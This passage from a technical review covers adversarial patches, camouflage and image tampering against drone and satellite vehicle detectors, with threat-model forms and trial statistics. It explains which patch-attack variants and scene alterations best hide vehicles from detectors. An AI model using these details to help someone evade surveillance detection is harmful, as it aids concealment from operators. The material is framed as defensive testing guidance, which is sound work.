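| Moving toy cars, printed transfer patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The detector YOLOv11n is about 5 MB, small enough for a drone, while YOLOv3 is 241 MB. Wang and colleagues used 541 pictures of a car park for the drone tests.

They also tried randomised smoothing, JPEG compression and PAD. On the side street, the defences other than ARMOR scored 0.31 to 0.48 against the transfer patch and 0.14 to 0.30 against the white-box patch. ARMOR scored 0.62 against the white-box patch, and the headline gain is its 0.32 lead over the best of the others. The comparison may even favour the other defences, because the white-box patch used on these add-on defences was made against the underlying fine-tuned detector, without accounting for the defence.

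The other headline claim, a score above 0.90 without patches, holds for the street and just about for the car park. It doesn't hold under simulated weather, where ARMOR scored 0.85, or on the toy cars, which were palm-sized pull-back models that stood in for fast cars and blurred as they moved. On the toy cars without patches, ARMOR scored 0.65, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.95. Wang and colleagues suspect that ARMOR ties the detector closely to how the cars look in its training pictures, none of which were blurred. A team whose vehicles or sensors change often could lose more from this than it gains against patches.

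### What confidence leaves out

The ablation study adds the parts of the training one at a time, which shows where the gains come from. In each pair of numbers, the first is for images without patches and the second is for images with the white-box patch.

| Training | Confidence | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.89, 0.11 | 0.98, 0.27 |
| With weather added | 0.96, 0.14 | 1.00, 0.95 |
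| With random patches added | 0.96, 0.25 | 1.00, 0.92 |
| With the black-background phase added | 0.81, 0.59 | 0.64, 0.30 |
| With the mixed phase added (ARMOR) | 0.92, 0.62 | 1.00, 0.97 |

Simulated weather alone produced nearly all the gain in average precision, and the full method added only 0.02. The two measures differ because average precision depends on how the boxes are ranked, not on a threshold. After fine-tuning with weather, the patched cars scored only 0.14 on average, but almost nothing else in the picture scored higher, so an operator could probably have found most of the patched cars on that street by lowering the threshold.

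The street camera hardly moves, so the detector has learned its background well and produces few false boxes. A threshold of 0.1 would be much harder to use at a new site, where it could give the analyst too many false alarms. For an operator who keeps the usual threshold of 0.5, confidence is the more relevant measure, and ARMOR's advantage holds.

The white-box attack left an average confidence of 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the cars fall below the 0.5 threshold and are hidden, even though the average is above it. The strongest version of the attack that Wang and colleagues tested started from random colours instead of the transfer patch and lowered the average to 0.48.

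The only test of strips on the ground beside the car used an existing transfer pattern. ARMOR scored 0.78 against it, and the others scored 0.21 to 0.66. There was no white-box version because making one was estimated to take over 600 times the resources of a white-box roof pattern. It is therefore unknown how ARMOR performs against an attacker who designs ground strips with access to the detector.

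All the vehicles were cars, and the full-size ones were photographed from no more than about 60 m. The printed tests included neither a random sheet nor a white-box patch. ARMOR also places its training patch in the middle of the box, a practice Li and colleagues avoided, and every car in the last two phases has a patch. The detector might have learned that a noisy rectangle marks a car. Wang and colleagues don't report what it does with a patch on empty tarmac, where a false box would help an attacker who wants to waste the analyst's time.

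### Do roof patches act on relevant features?

Wang and colleagues claim that roof patches exploit the car's own features, while pixel-level training mainly removes sensitivity to irrelevant features such as the background. They use this to explain ARMOR's results, but their experiments don't settle whether it is true.

If roof patches work through the car's own features, training on altered cars should help a lot. Random patches raised the white-box score from 0.14 to 0.25, but the black backgrounds raised it from 0.25 to 0.59. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had learned to concentrate on the car. The result is equally consistent with the patch succeeding partly because the detector relies on the surroundings when the car looks odd, in which case a roof patch also exploits irrelevant features.

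The second piece of evidence is a measurement of the network's internal representations of clean and patched images. ARMOR's were slightly simpler, averaging 1.64 dimensions compared with 1.74 for the undefended detector, but the standard deviations were above 0.5. The undefended detector had also never trained on the street, so the difference may come from ordinary fine-tuning. For both detectors, roof patches changed the representations mostly along the directions in which the data naturally vary. That can't show that patches work differently from faint pixel-level noise without the same measurement for the noise.

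Training a detector on pixel-level adversarial examples would directly test whether such training reduces only sensitivity to irrelevant features. Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training by fine-tuning, found it "highly unstable", and did not report the numbers. They had a few hundred labelled images and used a YOLO network, for which adversarially pre-trained backbones are scarce, and both conditions make the method harder. A team with similar data and a similar network should take the instability seriously, but it doesn't show that pixel-level training reduces only sensitivity to irrelevant features.

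### Pictures of nets, paint and dummies

For conventional deception, the inner step can be a choice from a collection. Suppose a team has pictures of the same scene with each alteration $a$ in a set $A$, such as striped paint, tyres on the wings or a torn net. It can pick one at random for each training step, or pick the one that the detector finds hardest:

$$\max_{a \in A} L(\theta, x_a, y),$$

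where $x_a$ is the picture of the scene with alteration $a$. The search takes one forward pass for each alteration, so five alterations add five passes. Real photographs rarely come in such matching sets, but rendered ones can.

Rendering also gives correct labels without hand labelling. Li and colleagues drew a three-dimensional person in patterned clothing into 506 background photographs to test their detectors, and a team could draw painted lorries into its own tiles in the same way. One of the detectors that Hartnett and colleagues attacked grew out of an earlier RAND project that tested whether networks trained on video game frames would work on real pictures. The main risk is the gap between rendered and real images. If the renderer draws every net with the same weave and shadow, the network may learn those details instead of what a net looks like from above.

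Training on the collection protects against the alterations in it and, if it is varied enough, against similar ones. Lee and colleagues' library shows how narrow that protection can be. If the detector scores well on designs in the collection but badly on a design kept out of training, that is a sign it has memorised the collection. A rise in false alarms on farm nets, tarpaulins and painted playgrounds is another. Perfect nets and perfect dummies don't belong in the collection under the object's label, because the image no longer contains the information needed to tell whether the object is there.

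The cost is mostly labour, since people have to photograph or model the alterations and label the pictures. They have to repeat this work whenever the adversary changes the paint, while a random-patch generator needs no updating.

### The case for each target

Supporters of norm-bounded training point out that no one has to guess what an attacker will build. Li and colleagues argue that because the faint noise used in training covers the whole image, it reaches every place where an object might later appear. Li, Chen and Hu add that, with public backbones, their more robust detectors took about as long to train as ordinary ones.

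Those who prefer to train on patches reply that a detector often does poorly against threats it hasn't trained on, and that an attacker who can't edit the image file can't add noise to the whole image. Li and colleagues hold both views, so they combine the methods. Wang and colleagues emphasise how many labels a defence needs. A team that runs a single site can't use a defence that requires thousands more labelled images or a separate generative model, however well it does on a benchmark.

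The argument for training against camouflage nets and paint is that adversaries already use them. Until someone shows that an optimised patch works better, labelled images of real camouflage may be more useful than a patch optimiser.

There is also a case for first improving ordinary accuracy in changed scenes. In Hartnett and colleagues' desert trial, glare, dust and trees hindered the detectors even without an attack. The ARMOR figures also support this. Simulated weather lowered the undefended detector's score from 0.83 to 0.63 without a patch, and YOLOv11n scored 0.12 on ordinary cars until it had trained on pictures of the street. Adding weather to the training pictures raised average precision under the white-box patch from 0.27 to 0.95. This evidence favors working on ordinary accuracy first, since it helps with and without an attacker. That work isn't enough by itself against a white-box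 patch, because the average score stayed at 0.14.

### A rule by deployment

Whether adversarial training is worth its cost depends on how many targets the adversary will alter. Let $p$ be the share of vehicles under attack, $g$ the gain in the share of attacked vehicles that the detector finds, and $c$ the loss on ordinary vehicles. Let $w$ be the number of ordinary misses that would do as much harm as one successfully hidden target. The training pays if

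$$p\,w\,g > (1-p)\,c.$$

Average precision only roughly approximates the share of vehicles found, but it gives a sense of scale. For norm-bounded training with the better backbone on PASCAL VOC, $c$ is 10.7 points and $g$ is 32.1. If every miss counts the same, the training is worthwhile only when more than a quarter of all objects are under a pixel-level attack. With $w = 10$, the threshold is about 3%. For the *PBCAT* mixture on people under a patch attack, $c$ is 0.8 and $g$ is 40.3, so the threshold is about 2% even with $w = 1$. $c$ will be higher for small vehicles, so a team should use its own numbers.

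There is no published case of a norm-bounded attack on an overhead detector in service, so $p$ is probably very small for a team that controls its own files. Adversaries do alter the scene, however. It therefore makes sense to train on changes to the scene when attackers can reach nothing else, and to add norm-bounded training when images also pass through untrusted hands.

| Deployment | Train on |
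|---|---|
| Satellite images at 30 cm, vehicles, files from a trusted chain | Varied sites and weather, then pictures of nets, paint and other alterations whose labels people can recover, then random patches a few pixels wide |
| The same images, aircraft and ships | The same, with patches optimised at their true size in pixels |
| Drone images from below about 60 m, vehicles on the adversary's own ground | Pictures of the site or similar sites in varied weather, then random patches, then optimised patches if the attacker could obtain the detector or one like it |
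| Images from suppliers or archives that the team can't verify | Whichever of the above fits the resolution, plus norm-bounded noise |
| No adversary with a reason to hide anything, such as crop or flood mapping | Varied sites, sensors and weather only |

The first row leaves out finely patterned patches because the camera would blur them away. It includes random patches because they take almost no resources, though Wang and colleagues tested them only from low heights. In the third row too, a team with a few hundred labelled images should probably use nothing beyond random patches, unless its vehicles look much the same from month to month, in which case it could try ARMOR's black backgrounds.

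For the fourth row, signature checks come first, and norm-bounded training is for the images the team still can't verify with those checks. It works best in a mixture, with noise of about 4 steps on top of the patches and an adversarially pre-trained backbone. The team then has to test against patches again, because norm-bounded training alone made FCOS easier to fool with a patch.

Training could also include noise for a detector that sees only trusted files, because noise improved resistance to patches in *PBCAT*. Its purpose would then be to defend against attacks in the ground scene, so whether to keep it depends on how well the detector finds patched vehicles, not on how well it resists noise.

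If the noise makes the detector miss too many small vehicles, the team can train two detectors on the same data, only one of them with norm-bounded training, and send that one only the unverified images. Accuracy on the verified images then doesn't drop, but the team has to do a second training run and maintain a second model.

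## Writing the threat model down and testing against it

A threat model is easier to check if the team writes it as a form with the same eight entries every time. People who disagree can then argue about one entry, such as how large a sheet the attacker could use, rather than about whether the detector is "robust". Du et al. and Wang et al. each publish a short statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Neither statement includes the ground sample distance or the people who look at the images after the detector, and either can determine whether an attack matters.

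| Entry | What to write | Too vague to test |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The output that someone relies on, and the decision it feeds | "The detector" |
| Attacker's goal | Hide, create or relabel; which objects, and how many | "Degrade performance" |
| Reachable stages | Each stage of the imaging chain that the attacker could change | "Physical and digital" |
| Materials and area | Nets, paint, sheets or dummies, with the largest size in metres | "A small patch" |
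| Sensor and ground sample distance | Metres per pixel at the network's input, and the target's size in pixels | "High-resolution images" |
| Knowledge | Which of these the attacker has: the weights, a related public network, old pictures of the site, the detector's outputs | "Black-box" |
| Adaptation to the defence | How soon the attacker could change the attack, and how they would learn that it had failed | Left blank |
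| Human review | Who looks at which images, and what prompts them to | "Human in the loop" |

The fifth entry gives the pixel size after any resizing. Woo and Lee reduce every picture to 256 by 256 pixels, so a picture covering 50 m of ground from side to side would have pixels of about 20 cm.

Teams often overestimate what the attacker needs to know. The attack Hartnett and colleagues used targets the boxes the detector draws on unaltered images, so an attacker with a copy of the detector needs no labelled images.

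The team should date each entry and note whether it was observed, measured or assumed. Most entries about the attacker's knowledge will be assumptions, and a later reader needs to be able to distinguish them from measured values such as pixel size.

### Three completed forms

These three uses are invented. The pixel sizes in the second are based on the simulated camera of Shrestha and colleagues, where each pixel covers 8.4 cm of ground at 60 m.

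| Entry | Satellite images, 30 cm | Drone at 60 m | Images from a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Weekly count of lorries at 40 depots | List of cars in a storage yard | List of ships in 12 harbours |
| Attacker's goal | Conceal a build-up | Hide one or two particular cars | Hide a ship or add a false one |
| Reachable stages | The scene | The scene | The scene, the supplier's processing and the delivery |
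| Materials and area | Nets, paint, tarpaulins of any size; printed sheets up to 2 m | Roof sheets up to 1.2 by 0.8 m; strips on the ground; car covers | Any change to the file; paint and tarpaulins on the ship |
| Sensor and ground sample distance | 0.31 to 0.34 m; a lorry is 26 by 8 pixels | 8.4 cm; a car is 53 by 21 pixels | 0.5 m; a 60 m ship is 120 pixels long |
| Knowledge | Archive pictures of the depots | The public network that the detector started from, and pictures from the attacker's own drone | The public network, and every image before delivery |
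| Adaptation to the defence | New paint within a month | A new sheet before the next flight | A new change for every image |
| Human review | An analyst checks depots whose count changes by a fifth | An operator sees the boxes live | An analyst compares one delivery in 20 with another supplier's image |

For satellite images, the review rule in the first column fails when the attack works. If a depot goes from 30 lorries to 40 and crews put nets over ten of them, the count stays at 30 and no analyst looks. The team should add a few randomly chosen depots to each week's review.

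The training attack uses images of painted lorries, partly covered lorries and lorries under tarpaulins, with nets labelled as a separate class, followed by randomly coloured rectangles three to seven pixels long. It doesn't include norm-bounded noise because nobody in this threat model can access the image files.

The team tests the detector on pictures of ten depots kept out of training, adding the same kinds of alteration but in designs also kept out of training. It then tests 24 altered lorries of its own, four on each of six satellite passes, alongside unaltered ones. It has to record misses and false alarms separately because they cancel in a count. A detector that misses four of 20 lorries and reports four rubbish skips as lorries still counts 20.

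In the drone case, the attacker owns the yard, can photograph it at any time and may have a network much like the detector. The evidence that printed patches work is strongest in this situation. The training attack therefore starts with random-coloured rectangles on half the cars, at varying positions in the bounding box, followed by patches optimised against the detector as it trains. At 8.4 cm per pixel, a roof sheet is 14 by 10 pixels, so the optimiser should work at that size.

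The team runs a field trial on 24 different cars, using a printed patch that it has optimised against the finished detector. Each car also appears with a random-coloured sheet of the same size and with a bare roof. The attack counts as a success if, at the operator's threshold, the detector finds the car in fewer than a tenth of the frames that show it. A car cover would probably hide a parked car better than any patch, so the team also tests covers and asks the operator to report covered shapes.

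**Supplier.** Training can't help a detector find a ship that someone at the supplier has edited out of the image, so the team starts with signatures and comparisons. Checking one delivery in 20 gives a 5% chance of catching a single altered image. An attacker who keeps altering images has about a 50% chance of being caught after 14 altered images and a 95% chance after 59.

The team trains the detector against a mixture of altered ships and noise of up to 4 steps over the whole image, using a network whose backbone has had adversarial pre-training. It tests the detector with a norm-bounded attack of 8 steps, which it runs with several step sizes and adds before its own resampling and compression. The team makes one version of this attack on the public network and another on the finished detector. It then repeats the tests with patches, because training on noise can make some detectors easier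 to fool with them.

The team also runs a drill in which a colleague alters some deliveries without warning, painting the ship out of a few with image software. The team then counts how many of the altered deliveries its checks catch. If the checks catch almost none, better noise training won't fix the problem.

### The tests in order

The team runs the tests from cheapest to most expensive and can use each result to revise an entry on the form before paying for the next test.

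The team first measures clean accuracy, which is the share of vehicles found and the false alarms per image on unaltered pictures from the site where the detector will work. It should then calculate attack success only over the vehicles the detector found without the attack. Shrestha and colleagues do this, and they report the rate as undefined, not zero, when a network found none. The network on which their attack had the largest effect found only 678 of 2,534 vehicles in clean pictures. That effect, measured on about a quarter of the vehicles, is hard to compare with a smaller effect measured on nearly all of them.

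If the detector misses 40% of ordinary cars, an adversary can often hide a car without altering it. The team should then add "no alteration" to the materials entry and collect more varied pictures before working on attacks.

**2. Size-matched control.** The team pastes a random-coloured or plain rectangle where the patch would go. The attack's net success is

$$\text{net} = \text{success with the patch} - \text{success with the control}.$$

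In Wang and colleagues' car park images, random patches lowered the undefended detector's average confidence from 0.78 to 0.66, but the fine-tuned detector's only from 0.94 to 0.93. Ordinary fine-tuning nearly removed the effect of a random patch on the roof, but not that of an optimised patch.

A control can even help the network. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, a grey square on a box truck improved one pixel-labelling network's outline of the truck in 96% of pictures, because the network had been missing much of the truck's plain body. The team should therefore report controls by vehicle type. If a plain rectangle hides many vehicles, the team should change the knowledge entry to "none", since the attacker needs only a board or a tarpaulin.

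**3. Composited patch with the imaging losses.** The team pastes the patch at its true size in metres, then applies blur, resampling, haze and compression to the whole picture. Woo and Lee sensibly paste the patch first, then add the weather, then shrink the picture. But their software darkens a picture by multiplying its lightness by a random number between 0 and 1, so about one darkened picture in ten keeps less than a tenth of its lightness. Few real daytime images are that dark, so someone should look at the results.

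The team should run the optimisation at least three times. When Shrestha and colleagues repeated theirs from new random starting points, the patch that had been the better of two against one network became the worse. If the attack works without the losses but fails with them, the team can remove fine patterns from the materials entry, but it should keep large blocks of colour until it has tested them too. If the attack still works with the losses, the patch is a candidate for printing.

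**4. Transfer and defence-aware attacks.** After the transfer attack, the team runs a defence-aware attack, a white-box attack on the finished detector with the defence running. One such attack is not enough, as Wang and colleagues found when they varied theirs against ARMOR.

| Change to the white-box attack | ARMOR's average confidence |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 0.62 |
| A different optimiser | 0.66 |
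| Optimised on raw pictures only | 0.57 |
| Lowers the final probability instead of the value before it | 0.57 |
| Lowers the mean score instead of the highest | 0.52 |
| Starts from random colours instead of the transfer patch | 0.48 |

Starting from the existing transfer patch hindered the attacker, although it had seemed likely to help. The last version brings the average below the usual threshold of 0.5, and that average is the figure to put in a summary.

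Anyone running these attacks should also check that the attacker's loss falls. The attack whose loss had risen went from 0.2 to 5.6 percentage points of net success after Shrestha and colleagues changed its loss function and the way the software represented the decal's colours.

If the transfer attack fails but the defence-aware attack succeeds, the detector's safety depends on the threat model being right about what the attacker knows. The team then has to control copies of the weights and plan for a leak. If both attacks succeed, the detector needs retraining, whatever the team believes the attacker knows.

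**5. Nets and decoys.** The team runs the detector on real or rendered pictures of nets, covers, paint and dummies, and compares the miss rates with those for the optimised patch. If a net causes as high a miss rate as the patch and the target can stay under it, nets should come first in the materials entry. The team also shows these pictures to analysts who don't know the answers, and moves any alteration that fools them from the training set to the human review entry.

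This step also needs scenes with no targets, so the team can count false alarms. If a dummy fools the detector every time, the attacker's goal may need to include creating false objects.

A field trial needs to test the same vehicle with a bare roof, a random-coloured sheet and the optimised sheet. The three tests need to run in random order and within a few minutes, so that the light changes as little as possible between them.

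The crew should check the image scale on the day, using a vehicle of known length. If a 4.5 m car is 53 pixels long, the scale is 8.5 cm per pixel. Shrestha and colleagues used this method to recover their camera's distance after assembling their printed marker frame incorrectly. They also recommend checking before the session that the network can find the bare vehicles, a check they had not done for their pixel-labelling network.

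If printed sheets do better than the composites, the simulated losses are too harsh, and the team should repeat the third test with milder ones. If the sheets do worse, the team needs to check whether it ran enough trials to support that conclusion.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the attack really succeeds with probability $p$ and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no success in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To exclude $p$ at one-sided 95% confidence, that chance has to be below 0.05, so

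$$n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-p)}.$$

Shrestha and colleagues had 21 trials, but at the rate of 0.121 they simulated, it takes at least 24 to bring the probability of zero occurrences below 0.05 ($0.879^{23} = 0.051$ and $0.879^{24} = 0.045$).

| True success rate to exclude | Trials needed, all without a success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 12.1% | 24 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

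These are minimums, because a single success raises the number of trials needed. With one success in 24 trials, the upper bound is 18.3%, and excluding 12.1% with one success would take 38 trials. An attack with a true success rate of only 3% would succeed at least once in 24 trials about half the time, so planning for 40 trials is sensible.

Ruling out a particular success rate is also easier than measuring the rate precisely. If 12 of 100 trials succeeded, the 95% interval would still run from about 6% to 20%.

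Showing that a patch beats its control can take thousands of vehicles. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, RetinaNet lost 5.1% of vehicles with the decal and 3.4% with the control. An outdoor trial using separate vehicles for each condition would need about 1,700 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A trial that large is impractical, and a defender rarely needs it. Field trials are good at finding or ruling out large effects, such as a sheet that hides half the cars.

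### Frames are not trials

A drone that films three cars for 40 seconds at 25 frames per second records 1,000 frames. Each car has the same paint, the same sheet of paper with the same crease, and nearly the same light in every frame, so each extra frame adds very little information.

A standard formula gives the number of independent observations to which the footage is equivalent. For $k$ cars with $m$ frames each, and a correlation $r$ between frames of the same car,

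$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k\,m}{1 + (m-1)\,r}.$$

With three cars, 1,000 frames each and $r = 0.5$, the 3,000 observations are equivalent to about six independent ones. With $r = 0.9$, they are equivalent to just over three. Adding a car would raise both numbers, but filming for an hour would barely change them.

This changes how much a negative trial shows. Hartnett and colleagues saw no success in 22 videos of one Jeep, some of which had no patch in them. If all 22 had contained patches and counted as independent trials, they would have excluded success rates above 12.7%. If the videos count together as one trial, they exclude only rates above 95%. The right bound is somewhere between, since the light, height and patches varied, but the number of videos isn't enough to calculate it.

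Simulated images have the same problem. Shrestha and colleagues tested on 2,534 images of only three vehicles, so they calculated confidence intervals by resampling vehicles. One in nine resamples contains the same vehicle three times, so a 95% interval can exclude zero only if the effect appears on all three vehicles.

A reasonable unit for a trial is one vehicle on one flight or satellite pass, with the sheet reapplied for each trial. Even this can overcount the independent trials. The 24 lorries in the satellite example share six passes, so if haze determined the result on each pass, the team would have six independent trials and an upper bound of 39%.

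### Errors to look for in a robustness report

Most of these errors are visible without the data or the code.

| Error | How it shows in the report | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| No control | The results compare only "patch" with "no patch" | The same test with a random or plain sheet of that size |
| One metric only | Every result is an mAP, or every result is an average confidence | The share of attacked vehicles found at the operator's threshold |
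| Patch scaled to pixels, not metres | The patch size is in pixels or as a share of the vehicle | Pixels multiplied by the ground sample distance, compared with the printed size |
| Reused field data | Frame counts or scores match an earlier paper's | The date and place of filming, and who filmed |
| No adaptive attack | The patches are older than the defence, or come from a public collection | An attack on the finished detector, with its loss curve |
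| False alarms not counted | Every test picture contains a target | False alarms per image on scenes without targets |

Average confidence can improve while false alarms multiply, as happened in ARMOR's black-background phase. Reporting only the average confidence would have made that phase look like the right place to stop.

A scaling error can come from a software bug. Shrestha and colleagues report that their own code read the decal's size from a settings file instead of from the decal, and produced a plausible but wrong number without any warning. Proportions are worth checking too. Du and colleagues optimised a roof patch that was 1.25 times as long as it was wide, but printed it on a sheet that was 1.41 times as long as it was wide. Unless they left a margin, printing stretched the pattern by 13% in one direction. Their attack worked anyway, but a less robust pattern might have failed.

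Wang and colleagues report the same clean scores and standard deviations for the three detectors in their printed-patch test on the side street as in their digital test. The clean pictures therefore appear to come from the digital test set and not from footage shot on the day of the trial, so a change in light between the clean and patched images could account for some of the difference in scores. They also don't report how many cars or frames the printed test used, and without the number of cars, readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the result.
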